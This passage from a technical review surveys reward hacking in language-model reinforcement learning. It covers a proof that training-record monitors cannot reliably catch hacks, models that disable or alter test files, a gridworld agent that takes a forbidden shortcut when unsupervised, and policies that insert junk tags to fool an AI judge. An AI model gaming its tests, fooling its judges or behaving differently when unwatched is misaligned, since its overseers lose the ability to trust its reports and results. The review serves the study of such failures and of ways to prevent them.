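Moya and colleagues also derived a general condition for the hacked share to grow. For each group of responses, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, with subscripts $G$ for correct responses, $H$ for hacks and $N$ for rejected responses. Write $u=\bar s_G-\bar s_N$ and $v=\bar s_H-\bar s_G$ for the differences between them. The log-odds of a hack against a correct response change at the rate $v\cdot g$. Because the three groups' probabilities add up to 1, the gradient of the reward is

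$$g=p(1-p)\,(u+q\,v).$$

Substituting this gives the condition. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$u\cdot v+q\,\|v\|^2>0.$$

The first term is the leakage from correct responses to hacks, and the second is the hack bias.

Hack bias comes from the hacks the policy already produces. Each one earns a reward, which pushes the update towards more hacks. The bias is never negative and increases with the share of outputs that are hacks, so hacking can reinforce itself.

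Leakage is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For example, correct answers might be longer than rejected ones, and hacks longer still. A policy that learns to write longer responses would then produce more correct answers at first, but even more hacks. Leakage can also be negative, which holds hacking back. In the three-response example, leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows whenever hacks make up more than half of the accepted responses.

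Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial task with eight prompts, 48 responses per prompt and weights shared across prompts. The verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses. When hacks started at 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose along with the reward. When they started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They then kept the starting share at 30%, with an initial hack bias of 1.2, and changed only the rejected responses. Correctness kept improving with leakage of −3, eventually declined with −1, and declined soon after the start with +1. So the onset of hacking can depend even on wrong answers that the verifier correctly rejects.

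The same pattern appeared in a language model trained with ordinary sampled updates. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five seeds. The reward rose while correctness fell, and on test prompts the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final responses, although only 2.2% were correct.

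An acceptance rate of 99.4% rules out a collapse in reward but not entropy collapse, because a policy that copied every hint could have almost no entropy and still reach the same rate.

### Why the training record cannot reveal hacks

Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor using only the training record, such as one that tracks entropy, gradients or KL divergence, is guaranteed to catch reward hacking in a stable run. This holds even when the record includes every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients.

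The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. The same training program runs in both, starting with the same weights and random numbers. At the first step, it picks the same prompt and samples the same response, and the verifier gives the same reward, so the program makes the same update. Both worlds then have the same policy, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The training records therefore stay identical however long training lasts, so any alarm calculated from them goes off in both worlds or in neither.

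In the three-response example, entropy and KL do not reflect a large difference in accuracy. If the response that starts at 30% is instead the correct one and the response that starts at 20% is the hack, accuracy ends at 82% rather than 17%, but nothing in the training run changes. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.51 in both cases, and the KL from the starting model is the same.

In such a pair of worlds, an entropy or KL alarm has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. If it catches 90% of the runs with hacks, it also sounds in 90% of the matching runs without them. Combining several signals doesn't help, because they all come from the same record. An alarm can still show when a policy changed, so an engineer can use it to choose which rollouts to read. Penalties calculated from the record are limited for the same reason.

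The theorem rules out a guarantee for every task, but detecting hacks on a particular task may still be possible. The proof treats almost any division of accepted responses into right and wrong as possible, while in practice people know something about the task. If a response rewrites the test file, a programmer can see that it doesn't solve the problem, although the verifier accepted it. The response is in the record, but the knowledge that it is cheating comes from outside the record. Experience with similar runs can also help. For example, if hacks on some kind of task usually make responses suddenly shorter, monitoring response length may work well there.

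Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, describe a useful warning that draws on outside knowledge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

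At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might be exploiting them. Two other language models rated the replies. The ratings rose before hacking became common, and they predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ratings also drew on the two rating models' own knowledge of programming.

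Audits supply the missing information more directly. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted responses for true correctness and used the results to correct the updates. The model finished with 95.2% of its responses correct.

### Hacking rates in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the gameable version of the Countdown reward, plus a basic format term. Each model could edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. They used the exact check only to count hacks, meaning responses that passed the test without solving the original puzzle.

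Of eight instruction-tuned models trained with GRPO, only two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, ended with a hacking rate of about 60%. The other six models got better at the puzzle, so a loophole in the reward isn't enough to cause hacking.

The hacking rates changed when the researchers fine-tuned models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these 15,599 solutions were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after fine-tuning, but several found the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% in training and more than 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

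Another comparison used small models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples and varied only the share of those examples that were hacks. Hacking started later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the final hacking rate was about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares. The reward and the algorithm stayed the same, so the fine-tuning data affected both when hacking began and how common it became.

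As hacking spread, some models stopped using correct solutions they had already learned. Their measured reward rose while their true performance fell, so this was reward hacking rather than a sudden collapse.

It is less clear whether these policies kept their variety. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token, and 85.0% of the time when it sampled normally. Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of mode collapse around the exploit. But a policy that had collapsed to one response per puzzle would hack equally often under both methods, so the gap suggests some variety remained. Each model's exploits varied little. Nearly every hack by the 7B model disabled the test, while every hack by Qwen2.5-3B changed the target to a number the model could reach.

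On Countdown, training collapse and reward hacking have therefore each occurred without the other. Marek and Ryabinin's runs collapsed when the sampler was too noisy, even though the reward came from an exact check. When models could edit the test, they cheated while their measured reward kept rising.

### Gridworld agents that settle on a shortcut

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models to navigate small text maps. Each map has an observed reward, which GRPO trains on, and a hidden reward, which measures the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, the boat should complete laps, but it can collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the agent should avoid a dangerous shortcut, but it loses points for the shortcut only when a supervisor is present.

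The table compares the scores of two Qwen2.5 models before and after training. The scores after training are approximate, and the 7B figures for Absent Supervisor leave out one of three runs, which stalled.

| Task and model | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
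| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |

Training raised both the measured reward and the true reward, but it also opened a large gap between them. These runs are therefore not an example of true performance declining while the measured reward improves.

Another reason to doubt that Boat Race is a case of hacking is that the back-and-forth policy does not maximize the observed reward. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task scored about 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden one, beating the back-and-forth policy on both. Çağatan and Zhao also describe the problem as a failure of exploration, in which the trained models settled on the back-and-forth policy before sampling a full lap. This resembles the bandit in which a policy commits to the second-best arm. Absent Supervisor is a clearer case of hacking, because the agent earns more observed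 reward by taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent.

The reward curves in these two tasks mostly rose and levelled off, as they would in a stable run, but the paper doesn't report entropy or KL. When the researchers added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, the models settled on the same shortcuts. With a weight of 0.1, the outputs became incoherent and the reward swung between large negative values. In these experiments, the exploit persisted in stable runs, and the instability came from a change to the training objective.

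### Rewards based on the model's own confidence

The two failures are harder to separate when the reward comes from the model's own confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests several such rewards. Its main experiment used a majority vote, which needs no answer key. Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote eight answers to each problem, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one.

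At first the model did at least as well as one trained on the true answers. Later, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell while the majority reward kept rising. Entropy also fell faster than in the run with true answers. The two runs had the same model, problems and settings, so the difference in reward caused the decline.

The narrowing follows from the KL-penalized objective. If each round starts from the current policy and reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and then 97%. Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum, but He, Zuo and colleagues proved that the policy still ends up always giving the majority answer, provided that the majority doesn't change and every update makes some progress. The proof also holds when the majority is wrong. In a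 test with another confidence reward, they trained on 25 problems one at a time. The model switched between right and wrong on three and became surer of its first answer on the other 22.

On this account, narrowing begins with the first update, and accuracy falls later as wrong answers become fixed. The main experiment fits that order. But the reward measures agreement, so the narrowing is part of the hacking rather than a separate accident that led to it.

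Narrowing doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained a model on only 32 problems, its answers came to agree almost completely, yet it kept its accuracy in all three seeds over 600 steps. With 512 problems, accuracy collapsed in every seed. Training on the larger set moved the policy about twice as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The researchers suspect that training on a few problems changes the policy only locally, while training on many changes how it answers in general.

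Other confidence rewards led to more obvious exploits. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. Policies trained on this reward tended to write shorter and shorter responses. Another reward favoured low average entropy per token, and policies increased their reward by repeating text. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.4, adding 100 completely predictable tokens halves the average. Anyone looking only at the repetitive text could mistake this exploit for an ordinary entropy collapse.

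The optimization settings affected how soon training collapsed. The majority-vote run collapsed within 20 steps with 64 updates per batch, but lasted far longer with one. When there are many updates per batch, the model trains on majority votes from an earlier version of itself. Even with the most stable settings, training lasted only about 1,000 steps. The starting model also affected how long training lasted. Across seven models, it took 34 to 383 steps for fewer than 1% of rewards to match the true ones, and models that lasted longer generally gained more from training on true answers.

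In one experiment, researchers made 1,024 updates on a single batch with fixed majority votes. The majority reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. The wrong votes may have caused this, but so many updates on old rollouts could have ruined the policy even with correct rewards. Telling these causes apart would require a matching run with true answers.

Exploits also don't always lead to collapse. In another experiment, models judged their own Countdown solutions, and the accuracy of their judgements dropped around step 200. He, Zuo and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy trying to exploit its own judge. Accuracy then recovered, while the true reward kept rising.

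### When verifier errors disturb training

A verifier's mistakes might also disrupt learning without giving the policy a useful exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* tests this by adding errors to the reward from the first step, so the errors come before any damage. It is harder to tell which came first in an ordinary run.

In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in a riskier format, such as a decimal. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on these rewards lowered its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

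Ordinary exploitation is an unlikely explanation. A correct answer earned an average reward of 0.95 or 0.55, depending on its format, while a wrong one earned 0.20, so the reward still favoured correct answers. One possible loophole was that the software determined each error from the text of the response, so a wrong response that passed once would pass every time. A policy could in theory memorize such responses, but this would be difficult with long solutions.

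The paper also tests corrections for these errors. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the correction changes the two rewards as follows:

- an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 instead of 1
- a rejected answer gets (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14 instead of 0

Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0, as with a perfect verifier. In the test with format-dependent errors, this method raised final accuracy to 31.2%, and another method that directly reweights the updates raised it to 31.9%.

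These gains suggest that the policy could have learned from the same faulty verdicts, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the errors. GRPO usually scales rewards within each group, which would cancel the correction completely. The researchers therefore passed the corrected values straight to the update, so the corrected runs also used a different baseline. Some of the improvement may have come from that change.

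Errors from a real judge can do similar damage. When a language model supplied the reward directly, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy fell from 12.6% to 8.7%, while a rule-based checker raised it to 15.9%. The cause is less certain here, because a policy can learn what wins a judge's approval. The final scores aren't enough to tell whether Llama exploited the judge's mistakes or was misled by them.

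## Whether stabilization techniques raise or lower reward hacking

Stabilizers such as KL penalties, clipping and numerical corrections can change how much a policy hacks its reward, even though they don't identify which accepted responses are wrong.

A stabilizer that limits how far the policy moves should reduce hacking, because the policy is less likely to reach exploits that the starting model rarely produces, but one that lets training run longer could increase it. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, the shortcut spread after about step 250, so a model whose training crashed at step 200 would not have learned it.

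A stabilizer can also make the updates follow the given reward more faithfully. This should make the policy better at the task if the reward is exact, but it may make the policy better at exploiting the reward's flaws if there are any. One technique can have several of these effects at once, so only experiments can show which is strongest.

### A judge that the policy learned to fool

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, with and without stabilizers, using a reliable reward in some runs and an unreliable one in others. The reliable reward came from a program that compared the final answer with an answer key. The unreliable reward came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to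 5. Both rewards also included points for format.

The table shows accuracy on test problems, checked against the answer key. Gradient regularization is the paper's own method.

| Training | Answer key, 0.5B | Answer key, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
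| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the judge supplied the reward and there was no regularization, the 1.5B model ended far below its starting accuracy. The same algorithm reached 72.9% with the answer key, so the failure depended on the judge. In the 0.5B run, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags that caused the judge to misgrade answers. The measured reward never crashed, so this was reward hacking rather than a collapse in training.

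Both stabilizers raised accuracy much more when the reward was easy to game. For the 1.5B model, the KL penalty raised accuracy by 53.6 points when the reward came from the judge and lowered it by half a point when the reward came from the answer key. Gradient regularization raised it by 65.9 points with the judge and 2.8 with the answer key. If these techniques had only made optimization smoother, they should have helped about as much with the answer key, so most of the benefit with the judge probably came from reduced hacking.

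The sizes of these gains are less certain. The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds, but the paper gives no spread for the 1.5B results. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the KL penalty for these runs, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap. They also used a higher learning rate with gradient regularization than with the other methods.

A better judge helped too. With gradient regularization, the small judge gave about the same accuracy as a 4-billion-parameter judge did without it.

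### How gradient regularization works

Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty for the squared size of the reward gradient, so the policy maximizes

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to avoid sharp peaks, where a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot. Suppose two peaks are equally high, but at distance $x$ from the top the reward has fallen by $x^2/2$ on one and by $5x^2$ on the other. At a distance of 0.1, the gradients are 0.1 and 1, so the penalty is 100 times larger near the sharper peak.

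The software approximates the penalty's effect with two gradients. It calculates the first, $g$, at the current weights, then moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon g$ in the direction that lowers the reward and calculates the second, $g'$. The update uses $g+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g'-g)$. In the mathematics runs, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so this reduces to $g'$, the gradient from a slightly worse version of the policy.

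The link to reward hacking assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. If so, a reward that scores them very differently must be wrong about how they compare. For example, a judge is wrong to raise a score from 1 to 5 because of some extra brackets. Ackermann and colleagues proved a version of this for policies that choose continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, from a normal distribution. The proof doesn't fit language well, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

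The penalty also can't detect a reward that is consistently wrong. Moya and colleagues give the example of a verifier that accepts every response. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong.

They also tested gradient regularization on small bandit problems. When the policy was a neural network, hacks became more common whether or not they used regularization. In another test, the verifier accepted two groups of responses, and they scored each run twice, once with each group treated as correct. Without regularization, training always favoured the second group. With the strongest penalty, it initially favoured the first group, and later both groups became more common. So the penalty reduced hacking at first if the first group was correct, and increased it if the second was.

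### Why gradients may grow when hacking begins

In the unregularized 0.5B run with the judge, the gradient grew as true accuracy fell. Growing gradients are also a symptom of instability, but this pattern alone does not show that instability caused the hacking.

However, hacking can enlarge the gradient by itself. Suppose an exploit earns one point more than an ordinary response, and a single logit controls how often the policy uses it. If the policy uses the exploit in a fraction $h$ of its responses, the gradient is $h(1-h)$. This is about 0.01 when $h$ is 1%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and about 0.01 again when it is 99%. The gradient would therefore rise and then fall as the exploit spread, even if every update worked as intended.

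Gradient size is therefore an unreliable alarm, and in Moya and colleagues' example with three responses it shrank while hacks took over.

### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. This lets the policy move far from the starting model, but only in stages. The policy was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the simulated true reward. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

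| Model | Ordinary KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A single run with a weaker penalty can have the same optimum as several stages. Each stage's optimum multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. After $k$ stages the factor is $e^{kr/\beta}$, the same as for a single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Five stages with $\beta=0.3$ therefore have the same optimum as one run with $\beta=0.06$.

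These two settings reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. Gradually reducing the penalty also helped, but less than resets. The difference in gold score must therefore come from the path training takes, not from the optimum.

The researchers attribute it to the end of each stage, when the gradient shrinks. The proxy also became more accurate on the policy's responses during that phase. Several things changed together, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of final scores.

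Gradient regularization did better than resets in most experiments on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. For a 3B model, the win rate was 44.2% with no regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The researchers stopped each run early, based on its win rate in training, so these figures are weak evidence of how much each policy would have hacked later.

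The ranking may also depend on the task. In a small test with Pythia 1B on summarization, gradient regularization reached at most 58.4%, less than the KL penalty did with or without resets, although those runs may have differed in length.

### Is losing ground on harder questions hacking?

Ackermann and colleagues describe another result as hacking, even though a rule-based verifier checked the answers. They trained a 1.5B model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and grouped the test questions by the starting model's accuracy on similar questions. The table shows accuracy at steps 250 and 1,000.

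| Starting accuracy | No regularization | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.2% → 14.3% | 15.4% → 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 39.0% → 37.6% | 39.8% → 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 57.7% → 56.2% | 57.9% → 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 76.2% → 73.9% | 75.7% → 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 87.0% → 87.9% | 87.9% → 89.2% |

They argue that the unregularized policy hacked the reward by concentrating on the easiest questions. On the test set, the policy gained 0.9 points on the easiest group but lost more than that on most of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, average accuracy fell by a point. The largest loss was on fairly easy questions, with a starting accuracy of 60% to 80%.

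Even if trading hard answers for easy ones had raised the reward, it wouldn't necessarily have been hacking. If the goal is to answer as many questions as possible, a policy that gains ten easy answers and loses five hard ones has improved. It has hacked the reward only if the designers cared more about the hard ones.

The policy could still have hacked the reward, which included up to one point for features such as bullet points and words like "First", on top of two points for a correct answer. It could have earned more points for these features while becoming less accurate, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell whether it did. Overfitting to the training problems would also explain the decline in accuracy.

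The format result on grade-school problems fits the definition of hacking better. The reward gave up to three points for format and two for correctness. Without regularization, the 0.5B model followed the format slightly more closely than with gradient regularization, but its accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower. That drop in accuracy lowers the reward by only 0.08 points, which an extra 3% of the format points would more than offset.

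### What a KL penalty guarantees

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping because it didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. An unpenalized policy reached the same peak score but moved past it as training continued, so a penalty that held the policy near the peak would leave it with a higher score at the end of a long run.

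Moya and colleagues calculated how much a KL penalty can limit hacking in theory. Let $K$ be the KL divergence from the starting model. If training follows the exact gradient of $J-\beta K$, this quantity never falls. Since $K$ starts at zero and the average reward $J$ can't exceed 1,

$$K\le\frac{J-J_{\text{start}}}{\beta}\le\frac{1-J_{\text{start}}}{\beta}.$$

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of a hack can't change by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$.

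This limit is useful only when the penalty is very strong. Suppose the verifier accepts half of the starting model's responses. With the *DeepSeekMath* penalty of 0.04, $K$ can reach 12.5 and the limit on the change in probability is 2.5, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. With a penalty of 10, the probability of a hack can rise by at most 16 percentage points, but the best policy gets only 52.5% of its responses accepted, so it has learned very little.

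A KL penalty can also stop training from removing hacks. The penalized optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so if 10% of accepted responses were hacks at the start, 10% still are. This helps if training would otherwise have made hacks more common, but hurts if it would have made them rarer.

### Exploits that work on many problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a case in which a KL penalty prevented training from removing hacks. They trained a very small Transformer, with about 100,000 weights, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and shared by many or all of the problems in others. The verifier's false positive rate was the same in every run.

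Before training, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. Training without a KL penalty reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, accuracy averaged 84% and the hacked share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten seeds.

The difference arises because all the problems share the same weights. Suppose the verifier accepts the answer "37" on a fraction $u$ of problems, and accepts a fraction $V$ of all responses. A problem that accepts "37" gives it an advantage of $1-V$, and a problem that rejects it gives it $-V$. If "37" is equally likely on every problem and an update on one problem carries over equally to the others, the average push is

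$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

When the verifier accepts half of all responses, an exploit that works on 25% of problems gets a push of −0.25, and one that works on all of them gets +0.5. An exploit that works on 80% of problems gets +0.3 at that acceptance rate, but −0.15 once the verifier accepts 95% of responses. Training can therefore encourage an exploit early and discourage it later, so a stabilizer that keeps the run going could sometimes reduce hacking.

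This simple formula gives only a rough idea, correctly predicting the direction of the effect from other problems in 53% of individual cases, hardly better than chance. A version that used measured probabilities and overlap between problems was right in 70% of cases. But the role of shared weights is well supported. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

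Adding a KL penalty of 0.3 to the runs in which each problem had its own wrong answer led to more hacking than training without it. The hacked share stayed at its starting level instead of falling by 10 points, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. The model was tiny, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers during earlier training, so the result shows that a stabilizer can increase hacking but not how common this is in large models.

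### Entropy bonuses, clipping and numerical fixes

There is less evidence on entropy control. In Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld tasks, agents trained with a small entropy bonus still took the same shortcuts, while a bonus ten times larger made their outputs incoherent. An intermediate bonus might have worked better.

In theory, keeping entropy up could raise or lower reward hacking, because it keeps both rare correct solutions and rare exploits available. Luo and colleagues' STARE method, for instance, strengthens surprising tokens in responses that score above average. If a response scores well by cheating, the method would strengthen the cheating.

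The experiments on clipping, importance weights and numerical precision described earlier don't show whether those techniques raise or lower reward hacking. They mostly used answer keys, exact checks or random rewards, and measured accuracy or entropy instead of counting hacks. The experiments that counted hacks didn't compare these techniques. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping would have had no effect, and Li and colleagues used neither clipping nor importance weights in their GRPO runs.

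Numerical fixes make updates follow the reward more closely and let runs last longer. Both effects could increase hacking if the reward is flawed. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model on Countdown-Code with an ordinary sampler and with one that matches the trainer exactly, and counting the hacks in each case.

Making fewer updates per batch did delay hacking under He, Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote reward, but didn't prevent it.

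### Changing the reward or the training data

The interventions that Khalifa and colleagues tested on Countdown-Code show what methods more targeted than stabilizers can do. The researchers used the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model, one of the two that had hacked most.

One set of runs reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. This requires detecting hacks, which a program could do here by checking whether the model had changed any file it shouldn't have. Larger reductions worked better, as we would expect from GRPO's formula. If we ignore the format reward, a hack gets a negative advantage only if its reward is below the group's average. This happens when the share of real solutions among the responses that don't hack is greater than the reward for a hack. So the policy has to solve the puzzle in more than 25% of its other attempts if a hack earns 0.25, and in more than 75% if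 a hack earns 0.75.

The experiments also included telling the model not to change the test, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it can exploit the loophole and then removes that instruction for testing. In another run, all the hacks were removed from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began.

| Intervention | Effect on hacking | Effect on true performance |
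|---|---|---|
| Lower reward for hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none in testing | Low at first, then partly recovered |
| Hacks removed from fine-tuning data | Near zero | Reached about 78% |

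With the strict instruction, the model stopped hacking but also stopped solving puzzles. A low hacking rate can therefore come from a failed run, so researchers testing any stabilizer should also report true performance.

The best result came from changing the model's starting point by removing hacks from the fine-tuning data. This requires an accurate check for hacks, but only once, before reinforcement learning starts.

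When engineers repair the verifier instead, the result depends on which errors they fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing wrong answers that it each accepted on only one problem led to 90.9%. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 points.

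### Equal steps, equal KL and equal reward

Whether a stabilizer seems to reduce reward hacking can depend on when researchers compare runs with the same flawed reward.

| Run and step | Measured reward | KL from the starting model | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stabilizer, step 100 | 0.60 | 10 | 10% |
| No stabilizer, step 200 | 0.80 | 40 | 30% |
| Stabilizer, step 200 | 0.55 | 10 | 10% |
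| Stabilizer, step 400 | 0.80 | 20 | 40% |

Comparing the runs with and without the stabilizer at step 200, it appears to cut the hacked share from 30% to 10%. At a matched KL of 10 it makes no difference, and at a matched reward of 0.80 it appears to raise the hacked share from 30% to 40%. Comparing each run's best checkpoint will also make the stabilizer look harmful if the run without it crashes soon after step 200.

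Comparing runs with and without a stabilization technique at equal training steps shows the technique's effect for a fixed amount of training. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the starting model shows whether the technique does more than keep the policy close to that model. Comparing them at equal reward shows how much of the measured success is real, which matters most to someone who trains until the reward reaches a target.

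Training runs with the same number of steps and equal reward can differ greatly in how much the model hacks. Li and colleagues trained their small model for 400 steps at several learning rates. The table shows the results when the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem.

| Learning rate | Final measured reward | Change in hacked share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.997 | −5 points |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | +3 points |
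| 0.003 | 1.000 | +60 points |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | +87 points |

Lowering the learning rate also stabilizes training, and it prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In this case, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 greatly reduced hacking but left measured reward almost unchanged, so an engineer who looked only at final reward would have had no reason to choose the lower rate. The smaller steps may simply have kept the policy closer to the starting model, which could be tested by comparing the two rates at equal KL.
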